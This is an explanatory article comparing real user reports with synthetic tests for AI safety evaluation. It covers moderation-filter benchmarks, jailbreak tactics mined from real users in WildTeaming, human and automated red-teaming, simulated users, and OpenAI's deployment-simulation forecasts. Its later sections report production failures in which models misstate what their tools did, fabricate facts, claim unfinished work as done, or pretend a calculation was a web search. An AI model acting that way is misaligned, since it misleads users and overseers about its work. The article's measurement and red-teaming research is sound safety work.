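Anthropic doesn't report this kind of test for every model. The safety chapter of the September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 covers suicide and self-harm with synthetic single messages and simulated users, but doesn't include a replay of conversations that users reported through the feedback button. In long simulated conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 60%, Opus 5 scored 69% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, with margins of error of 9 points for Opus 5 and 14 for Mythos 5. The three models' ranges overlap, so the scores don't show which model handles such conversations best. Fable 5.1's score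 also can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 86% from December, because Anthropic regularly updates its tests.

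## What do real cases catch that other tests miss, and what do they miss themselves?

Anthropic's older models scored far lower on real conversations than on synthetic messages, but the two tests differed in too many ways for the gap to prove much about real material. Researchers have made cleaner comparisons for filters and jailbreaks by running real and invented text through the same system.

Real cases can include ways of writing that staff might not think to test. A staff member testing for threats to a former partner will probably write one message that says plainly what the sender wants. The man in the invented case spreads his request over four messages. He might also use slang, make spelling mistakes, paste in a long exchange of old texts or switch languages halfway through, and he may want his former partner back as much as he wants to frighten her. Staff could imitate any of this,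 but they would have to think of it first, and they can't cover a harm that nobody has put on the list of risks.

### Filters that met real users

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained three versions of a filter that OpenAI was building to screen the text going into and out of its models. The first learned from about 90,000 labelled examples from academic datasets and the web. The second also had 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third had all of these plus 60,000 labelled examples from production traffic. They then scored each version on production traffic.

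| Category | Public data only | With synthetic examples added | With production examples added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the filter's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of violations it catches) across all possible flagging thresholds. In seven of the eight categories OpenAI measured, the production examples raised the score more than the synthetic ones had. The exception was sexual content involving minors. On graphic violence, the synthetic examples made the filter worse.

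The comparison isn't entirely fair to synthetic data. The team had written many of the synthetic examples to fix particular weaknesses, not to cover every category, and the production examples came from the same traffic as the test. But the filter had to screen that traffic. Markov and colleagues explain that production messages were usually much longer than the public examples, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter.

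Real logs also contain text that few test writers would bother to produce, such as long messages of pasted books, fiction and code. A keyword search for insults and threats picks up these messages too. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a rule that discounts them removed about a quarter of the apparent insults and threats.

A year after OpenAI described its filter, Lin and colleagues tested it and Perspective on ToxicChat, their collection of opening messages to the Vicuna chatbot. OpenAI's filter caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and 84% of its flags were correct. Perspective caught 2.7%, and 91% of its flags were correct. HateBERT, an academic model for detecting hate speech, caught 77% of the toxic messages, but only 6% of its flags were correct.

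OpenAI had trained its filter partly on real traffic, so real data from one product evidently didn't prepare the filter for another. Lin and colleagues also used their own definition of toxicity, which may explain some of the misses.

They then trained the same small language model separately on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 score of 72%. The next best, at 52%, was trained on *ConvAbuse*, the collection of real conversations with older chatbots. Its results varied so much between runs that its lead over a version trained on web text (48%) means little. A version trained on ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset, caught 80% of the jailbreaks, almost as many as the ToxicChat version, but only a fifth of the messages it flagged were flagged correctly. The ToxicChat version had an advantage because its training and test messages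 came from the same two weeks and the same four labellers.

Newer models have closed most of this gap. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that models that read a written policy and apply it scored 76% to 81% on ToxicChat and 79% to 83% on Markov and colleagues' public test set. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat its safeguard models.

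Some of the remaining errors on ToxicChat may come from its labels. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) found records in which the chatbot's reply was empty, and others in which the label reflected what the user was attempting even though the chatbot had refused. A filter that correctly judges that the reply did no harm will be scored as wrong on such records.

The failures now seem worst in specialised settings. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a filter built by Roblox, the games platform, scores 79% on ToxicChat. On a test written around the platform's own rules, some rival filters scored below 30%, including ones that did well on general tests. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) shows the opposite error, where a filter flags too much. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material as unsafe, while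 OpenAI's filter flagged 2% and Google's 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, which is a poor rule for therapy transcripts.

There is also evidence that training on synthetic examples can be enough. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector, trained only on such examples, for conversations that become riskier over several turns. On conversations written by people, it had a 92% chance of scoring a randomly chosen risky conversation above a randomly chosen safe one. Llama Guard 3 had a 70% chance, and Qwen3Guard, another general filter, did best at 99.7%. The test conversations may not come from real use, even though people wrote them.

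### RealHarm and the harms missing from the lists

*RealHarm* offers evidence on whether real incidents include harms that risk lists overlook. Le Jeune and colleagues blamed most of the incidents they reviewed on flaws in the model, and 9% on technical faults. False or invented information was the most common hazard, at more than a third of incidents. In one conversation, someone asked Meta's BlenderBot who is a terrorist, and it named a Dutch politician.

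Some of the other categories don't fit on a list of dangerous requests. About a tenth of incidents were "interaction disconnect", as when a chatbot ends a conversation after the customer has said they have more questions. Another tenth were "operational disruption", in which a user gets the system to break its operator's rules, for instance by promising free products. In 69% of incidents the company made no visible change to the product, in 19% it patched the system, and in 12% it shut the system down.

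Misinformation was already a known risk, so a collection of real cases mainly helps show how common it is relative to other risks. Even that comparison is limited, because which incidents the researchers could find depended on publicity. They say that risk lists are still needed to identify harms before they happen.

The researchers also tested how many of the incidents a filter would have stopped. They ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models on the 68 bad conversations and the 68 corrected versions.

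| System | Bad conversations caught, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
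| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The percentages in the last column come from the paper's raw counts. The paper's own "false positive rates" are the share of each system's alarms that were false, which gives 40% for LLM Guard instead of 51%.

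Lakera's system barely distinguished the two halves of the dataset. OpenAI's filter and Perspective raised no false alarms but missed about nine incidents in ten. Neither can check facts, and much of the dataset is misinformation, so they weren't built to catch many of the incidents they missed.

The scoring was lenient toward systems that can't read whole conversations. In a bad conversation, an alarm on any message counted as a success, even if the user's words triggered it. In the corrected version, the researchers checked only the chatbot's replies. A filter that reacted only to the user's words could therefore score a success on the bad conversation and avoid a false alarm on the corrected one.

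The general-purpose models also had an advantage, because the researchers gave them *RealHarm*'s own list of hazards, and GPT-4o had written the first drafts of the corrected replies it later judged. These models are slower and more expensive than a dedicated filter. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark, and the one-conversation difference between GPT-4o and Claude shows why.

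### Jailbreaks from ordinary users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched a larger set of real conversations for different tactics, meaning devices that make a model more likely to comply. The researchers took single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's filter had flagged, and kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and new ones, and found 105,438 instances, which software grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics.

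| Source | Prompts examined | Clusters of tactics | Clusters per 100 prompts | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 16,854 | 5,688 | 34 | 6.3 |
| DAN, a set of known jailbreak templates | 666 | 510 | 77 | 6.6 |
| PAIR, an automated attacker | 400 | 162 | 41 | 4.6 |
| TAP, an automated attacker | 398 | 149 | 37 | 4.7 |
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers' attacks | 500 | 66 | 13 | 1.8 |

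The paper concludes that real users supply the richest set of tactics. Their prompts did yield the most clusters in total, but the samples differ enormously in size, and real users' prompts yielded slightly fewer clusters per prompt than PAIR's. The per-prompt comparison is unfair to real users, because tactics repeat more often in a large sample than in a small one. A proper test would draw 400 prompts from each source.

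Real jailbreaks used more tactics per prompt than the automated ones and many more than the crowd workers' did, a measure that doesn't depend on sample size. Selection explains some of the difference, since the project had discarded every real prompt that failed to get a harmful reply. The project also relied on a model to count the tactics.

The finding about crowd workers may matter most, because safety training at the time relied heavily on data from them. This evidence suggests that people who wanted something from a chatbot were more inventive in trying to get it than crowd workers who were paid to attack one.

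### Most public tests are still invented

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who created them. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 onwards, 21 consisted entirely of prompts or questions written by a model.

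Many of the datasets also reuse material from older ones (10 of 43 new datasets in 2023 and 34 of 59 in 2024), so a weakness in one can spread to many others. The review counted only datasets that anyone can download, which leaves out the tests that companies build from their own traffic.

A later study, *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), examined two of the most influential sets of invented prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench. It found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had less repetition, with 16% of its prompts having a near-duplicate under the looser definition. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies too, so the number of prompts makes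 the result look more reliable than it is.

Golchin and Wetter also object that the prompts are full of phrases that announce bad intentions, such as "without getting caught", and argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write like this. The word counts show how the datasets are written, but the claim about real attackers is an assertion that the researchers did not measure. Some real users are blunt, and OpenAI easily found blatant requests in WildChat for its test of o1.

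Using real cases doesn't solve the shortage of non-English data either. Röttger and colleagues found that 78.5% of the datasets they reviewed were in English only. More than 99% of ToxicChat is also in English, as was about 95% of the training data for OpenAI's 2022 filter. Real logs contain the slang and languages of the product's users; RICoTA, for example, has Korean slang because Luda had Korean fans.

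OpenAI tested four open models on its older standard test and on its Production Benchmarks, a set closer to real use. All four scored a perfect 1.000 on the older test of help with violent crime. On the production set they scored 0.817, 0.792, 0.744 and 0.657, so only the newer test showed differences between them. But OpenAI had deliberately made the production set harder, with longer and less straightforward conversations, and writers could in principle have invented conversations just as hard.

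### What reports can't supply

Some harms are too rare or too new to appear in user reports. Markov and colleagues found that hateful threats made up 0.017% of sampled prompts. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 random prompts to find a hundred examples. Serious attempts to make a biological weapon would be far rarer, and developers can't wait for a victim to complain before testing for them. Even Williams and colleagues, who argue for testing on ordinary traffic, consider traditional tests crucial for such risks.

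Reported cases may also miss abuse that a new ability makes possible. Suppose a company is about to let its chatbot send messages on a user's behalf. Its files may contain many complaints about threats that the chatbot wrote, but none about threats that it sent on a schedule from several accounts. To test for that before the feature has any users, somebody has to invent the case.

Invented examples can also help a developer find real ones. OpenAI had no suitable public data on self-harm when it started, so it used GPT-3 to generate some from templates. Once it had a working filter, the team selected production messages that the filter flagged as suspicious or scored as uncertain, and mixed in some random ones. In one experiment, this raised the share of self-harm in the messages sent for labelling from 0.09% to 1.85%.

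An early version of the same project's filter treated "I hate black cats" much like an attack on Black people. The team wrote template sentences with either a group of people or a harmless object in the same slot, and trained the filter on them. Real logs seldom contain two messages that differ by a single word, so they would have shown less clearly what the filter was reacting to.

More data does not replace this kind of care. The filter got worse when the team added loosely labelled synthetic text twice the size of its existing training set.

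Invented tests also cover a subject more evenly than real cases. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) shows this outside safety, in a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Synthetic questions covered the whole collection, while real people mostly asked about class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. A system that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would score 0.545 on the real questions but only 0.233 on the synthetic ones. An abuse dataset made up mostly of one kind of complaint has the same weakness, since a model could pass most of it by learning a single rule.

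In the same study, nearly half of the real questions needed live information or a polite admission that the system couldn't answer. Despite their even coverage, the synthetic questions never tested this, because the generator wrote each one from a document that contained the answer.

### Hired attackers and automated ones

Much of today's red-teaming builds on work that paid people to provoke a model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowd workers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. The workers chose their own topics and tried to make the assistant say harmful things. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers found offensive language as well as subtle failures, such as non-violent unethical advice.

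About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people, so the dataset reflects what a small group thought to try. That group was also whiter and better educated than the American population. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues more broadly that treating safety as a contest with an attacker often sidelines harms that don't require an attacker, such as a model that serves speakers of a dialect badly.

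Ganguli and colleagues also describe earlier work by Ethan Perez and others, who had a language model write attacks on a chatbot. The model started from about 5,000 conversations in which crowd workers had provoked chatbots. The attacks identified groups of people whom the chatbot discussed offensively, and got it to reveal personal information and private training data. Ganguli's crowd workers found similar harms.

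More recent comparisons of manual and automated attacks show no clear winner. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the same challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic search. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed a new idea. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared contestants with an automated attack in 29 scenarios, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. The comparison counted any contestant's success as a success for the whole group, so it doesn't show how well one person would do.

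*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) suggests that attacks devised by people and attacks proposed by an automated system complement each other. The system succeeded in 75% of cases with the human attacks, 78% with its own, and 82% or 86% with both kinds (the paper gives two figures). Attacker models have improved since 2025, so these results may understate what automation can do now.

Success rates also don't show whether an attacker found many tricks that work or repeated the same one. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, say that several systems that learn by trial and error end up with a narrow range of successful attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how varied the attacks are alongside their success rate.

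None of these studies compares attackers with people who reported a harm. Red-teaming, whether by a contestant or an attacker model, is a deliberate attempt to break something. A person in distress who gets bad advice from a chatbot isn't trying to break it, so neither kind of red-teaming is a natural way to find that failure.

### Simulated users are too easy to talk to

Simulated users are supposed to reach those ordinary conversations. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. The researchers had a model reduce each of about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to a short task description, such as writing a résumé for an accounts job. Seven simulators then acted out the same tasks with a chatbot.

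Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that worked from instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102. Most of them made far fewer language errors than real users, and they gave more unprompted details about the simulated user's life and plans. They also praised the chatbot much more often. A chatbot that needs clear, complete and friendly instructions would therefore do better in the simulation than with real users.

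The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. It wrote 90 words per conversation, made slightly more errors than people did and generally came closest to real behaviour. Its training data included WildChat, which gave it an advantage.

UserLM did much less well in a study with live participants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and compared them with 31 simulators. They scored similarity out of 100 by averaging six measures, including style, how users gave information, how they reacted to errors and how often the agent succeeded. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, the best simulator scored 76.0, and UserLM scored 62.0.

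The best simulator was weakest on style, scoring 45 compared with 87 for people. Simulators generally gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where a person would have complained. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users, so better models alone may not fix the problem.

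The 451 people were paid to play customers with somebody else's problem, so real customers with a missed flight might differ even more from the simulators. Averages can also hide which users are affected. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users obscure differences between demographic groups.

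Simulated users may not always make a model look too good. Liu and colleagues left out WildChat's toxic conversations, and Zhou and colleagues studied customer service, so neither covered people who misuse a chatbot or are in crisis. OpenAI's adversarial simulations of self-harm conversations may have made a model look worse than it is. How hard a simulated user is to deal with depends largely on the instructions, and the only way to check those is to compare the simulations with real conversations.

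### Varying real cases by machine

Some projects try to keep the variety of real material while producing the volume and control of synthetic tests. WildTeaming, for example, collected tactics from real users and had a model combine them into new attacks. Against GPT-4, the method succeeded on 80% of harmful requests, barely more than PAIR's 79%. It had a larger advantage in finding different successful attacks on the same request, where it scored 60% and PAIR 45%, averaged over targets of one to five attacks. The tactics from real users seem to have increased the variety of the attacks more than their strength.

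The project also produced WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts and replies. It includes harmless requests that resemble the attacks, to discourage models from refusing safe requests. Zymet and colleagues have since refined the general idea. They note that combining crowdsourced requests and tactics at random limits the attacks' success, so their system learns which combinations work and is rewarded for variety.

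Variation has drawbacks. In the re-enactments by Liu and colleagues, reducing a conversation to a description of its task removes most of the detail that made it realistic. The man's case might become "a user asks for help writing to a former partner and grows more hostile." A simulator would probably act this out in tidy paragraphs that explain how he feels. The spelling, the pasted texts and the slow change of tone would be gone, although these may be what made the original model respond badly.

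Variants also add less evidence than their number suggests. If testers write m versions of each of k cases, and results on versions of the same case have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth roughly this many independent cases:

effective number of cases = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten versions of each of *RealHarm*'s 68 conversations would make 680 tests. If results on versions of the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the 680 tests would be equivalent to about 124 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 83. Although this material is better than AdvBench's, testers would repeat AdvBench's mistake if they reported 680 cases without saying that they came from 68 conversations.

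Changing a case can also make its label wrong. If a model rewrites the man's former partner as a character in a play, the request may become acceptable, and a test that still counts only a refusal as correct would be mislabeled. *RealHarm*'s corrected conversations avoid most of these problems because only the chatbot's replies differ from the originals. Testers could vary the man's messages in a similarly limited way, changing one detail, such as the language or the relationship, and having a person check the verdict again. But a reviewer would then have to spend time on every variant, which machine variation was meant to avoid.

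## What does a score on reported cases say about failure rates in ordinary use?

A model that fails 10% of a set of reported cases probably fails in far fewer than 10% of ordinary conversations, because the set contains only conversations in which something went wrong. The score is also a poor guide to which failures are common, because people report some kinds much more readily than others. Making ten variants of each case doesn't fix either problem, since the variants share whatever led someone to report the original.

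### How reporting distorts the mix

A failure enters an abuse dataset only if it happens, somebody reports it and a reviewer confirms the report. Leaving aside false reports that reviewers confirm by mistake, each type of failure makes up a share of the dataset that follows this rule:

share of dataset ∝ prevalence × chance of report × chance of confirmation

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 harassing replies and gives 400 pieces of subtly bad advice in every million conversations. People usually notice harassment, but they may follow bad advice for months without realising it is bad. Reviewers also find the advice harder to judge.

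| Per million conversations | Harassing replies | Subtly bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 400 |
| Share that someone reports | 10% | 0.5% |
| Share of those reports that reviewers confirm | 80% | 50% |
| Cases in the dataset | 8 | 1 |

The dataset has eight cases of harassment for each case of bad advice, but in ordinary use bad advice is four times as common as harassment, so 500 failures would include 400 of bad advice and 100 of harassment. A new model that never harassed anyone but gave the same bad advice as before would pass eight of every nine test cases, or 89%, while removing only 100 of the 500 failures. A model that stopped giving bad advice but still harassed people would pass one case in nine and remove 400 failures.

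*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, describes this bias in public incident databases. These databases are more likely to include sudden, alarming events that lead to news stories or legal action. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or slow persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event to report. Every incident in the study also came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so none of the records contains a child's own account.

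Changes in reporting can look like changes in the models. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the OECD's incident monitor for American cases linking chatbots to self-harm, and found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. A survey cited in the paper found that the share of American adults who used chatbots for health information doubled to 32% over the same period. If use by people at risk also doubled, a roughly fivefold increase would remain unexplained. Chatbots may have done more harm per user, or journalists and lawyers may have paid more attention. Some of the entries were general warnings about chatbots rather than individual incidents.

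A developer could correct for the distortion if it knew how likely each kind of failure was to be reported and then confirmed. It would divide the 8 confirmed reports of harassment by 0.10 × 0.80 to get 100 harassing replies, and the 1 confirmed report of bad advice by 0.005 × 0.50 to get 400 pieces of bad advice. To estimate the chance of a report, it could search a representative sample of conversations for failures and check how many of them users had reported. If users reported 0.5% of bad advice, it would need to search about half a million conversations to find about 200 pieces of bad advice, of which about one would have been reported. The corrected count would still be unreliable, because one more confirmed report of bad advice would raise the estimate from 400 to 800.

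### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

Even if users reported every failure, choosing cases because a model failed on them would make the next model look better than it is. Suppose testers run a model on 1,000 prompts. It fails 10% of the time on 900 of them and 90% of the time on the other 100. The testers keep every prompt it failed on and run the same model on them again.

| Prompts | Number | Failures on the first run | Failures when the same model retries those prompts |
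|---|---|---|---|
| Usually handled well | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Usually handled badly | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 90 |

When a model is retested on prompts selected because it failed them once, it can seem to have halved its failures even though it hasn't changed. This happens if it usually handles half of those prompts well and failed them the first time by chance. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. User reports are especially prone to it because a person normally reports one reply, and nobody knows how often the model would have given it.

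Testers make the opposite mistake when they pick the highest-scoring option and take its score at face value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes a researcher who tries several instructions for a model and keeps the one that scores highest. That score is partly luck, so the instruction will tend to do worse on new material. *BRIDGE* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best of many candidate models. A developer can make both mistakes in one release by testing on cases where the old model happened to do badly, then announcing the top candidate's score. To avoid the second mistake, the developer can choose the candidate on one set of cases and measure it on another.

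Rerunning the old model on the selected prompts corrects for cases that were chosen because it happened to fail once. In the example, the testers would compare the new model's failures with the old model's 90 failures on the rerun instead of the original 180. They could also keep only the prompts on which the old model fails twice in a row. That would leave about 90 prompts, and the old model would fail on 82% of them if it were run again. But this rule would also discard about 19 of the 100 prompts that the old model usually handles badly.

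A rerun doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, however. Suppose that a new model also fails on 18% of the 1,000 prompts, but has unrelated weak points. On the 180 prompts that the old model failed, the new one would fail about 32 times and the old one 90 times. If the testers had chosen the cases from the new model's failures instead, the result would reverse. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is usually smaller, but it favours the model whose failures weren't used to choose the cases.

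thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on those models, raises this concern about the conversations that users flagged for factual errors. If the flagged replies came from GPT-5.5, the test would be biased against GPT-5.5, and thezvi would have liked results for older models as a check. OpenAI says only that users of its "prior models" flagged them.

In its tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured both whether a model repeats the specific error a user had flagged and whether it makes any error at all. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. A test built largely from GPT-5.5's own mistakes would tend to produce this pattern even if Sol were no better, but so would a real improvement on the kinds of facts that users check.

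OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in the fixed jailbreak set it used for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and Sol to do worse on them.

### Forecasts from ordinary conversations

To learn how often a model fails, testers need conversations that weren't selected for containing failures. In a June 2026 study, Williams and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which they call deployment simulation. They replayed a random sample of one model's ChatGPT conversations on its successor, and autograders counted the failures to forecast how often the successor would fail. After the successor's release, the same autograders counted failures in its real conversations, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the actual rate.

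The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine involved the model's conduct, mostly dishonesty such as claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. The study's rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the researchers used only the conversations of people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among others.

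Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, publishing their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. They expected the simulation to forecast failure rates better than either an assumption that the rates would not change or forecasts based on challenging prompts. They also expected that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

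The researchers preregistered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which counts in the researchers' favour.

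### Hard prompts and real rates

Testers choose challenging prompts because a model has failed on them, so these prompts have much the same bias as reported cases. The table compares GPT-5.4's failures on these prompts with those in production.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 production replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
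| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 failed on harassment about 330 times as often on the challenging prompts as in production. The categories rank in a broadly similar order in both columns, but the proportions on the challenging prompts are a misleading guide to those in production. Failures involving graphic violence were 2.5 times as common as those involving sexual content on the challenging prompts, but only one-eighth as common in production.

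A developer could try to predict production failure rates from test scores. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the logarithm of earlier models' scores to the logarithm of their production rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate from its score. With only three earlier models to fit, the forecasts were sometimes far off. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the method forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 11.4.

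### What the simulation got right

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared nine disallowed-content categories over three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict. The production rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), while challenging prompts predicted it in seven (54%).

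The extremism prompts explain much of this difference. All four models scored perfectly on them, so they couldn't predict any change, and the researchers counted this as a miss for each of the three releases. Without extremism, the simulation was right about nine of the other ten changes, and the challenging prompts were right about seven. The researchers made forecasts without seeing the outcomes for only four of the 13 changes, all for GPT-5.4, and reconstructed the other nine forecasts afterwards.

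A developer can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5-fold, so the simulation's 92% accuracy on those changes isn't the chance that any given forecast of a rise or fall will be correct. Over all 27 changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and challenging prompts did so 16 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and challenging prompts nine times.

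Forecasting exact rates was harder. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
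| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

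Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming no change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study doesn't support the first hypothesis. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the assumption hard to improve on. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was more accurate in eight.

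The evidence that the simulation beats challenging prompts is stronger but still modest. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories. The statistical test gave p = 0.047, meaning a result this favourable would occur about 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The forecasts filed before release gave p = 0.13, and those of 20 April gave p = 0.006. Because the final figure includes corrections made after the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirming the hypothesis.

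OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 1.5. To find the source of the larger errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production traffic and compared the failure rates with the real ones. Any difference had to come from the simulation, for instance from tools that behaved differently, and such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, differences between the old and new conversations would still have caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold.

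Even an accurate forecast of failure rates goes out of date. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between a model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 had forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The study later measured 63 per 100,000.

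OpenAI now runs the old model through the simulation too, for the same reason that testers should rerun it on reported cases. Comparing the two simulations removes errors that affect both models equally. For Sol, this comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5, while the Production Benchmarks showed almost no difference between them. It also predicted about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI called a change significant if noise alone had less than a 10% chance of producing it. It did not adjust for the number of categories, so one false alarm among the ten or so would be unsurprising. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

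### The lowest rate it can detect

Williams and colleagues also had a model search the conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The only significant new kind that they knew of in the releases they studied was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their later simulation of that release showed that the search would have found it. This result is useful because the search doesn't depend on complaints, and a user who gets the right answer has no reason to report how the model did the sum. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, so finding it doesn't show how well the search would find others.

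For GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. The 0.003% threshold comes from assuming that the search will detect anything that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour at that threshold would occur about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The search could easily miss rarer behaviour. OpenAI puts the method's limit for known behaviours at about one in 200,000 messages.

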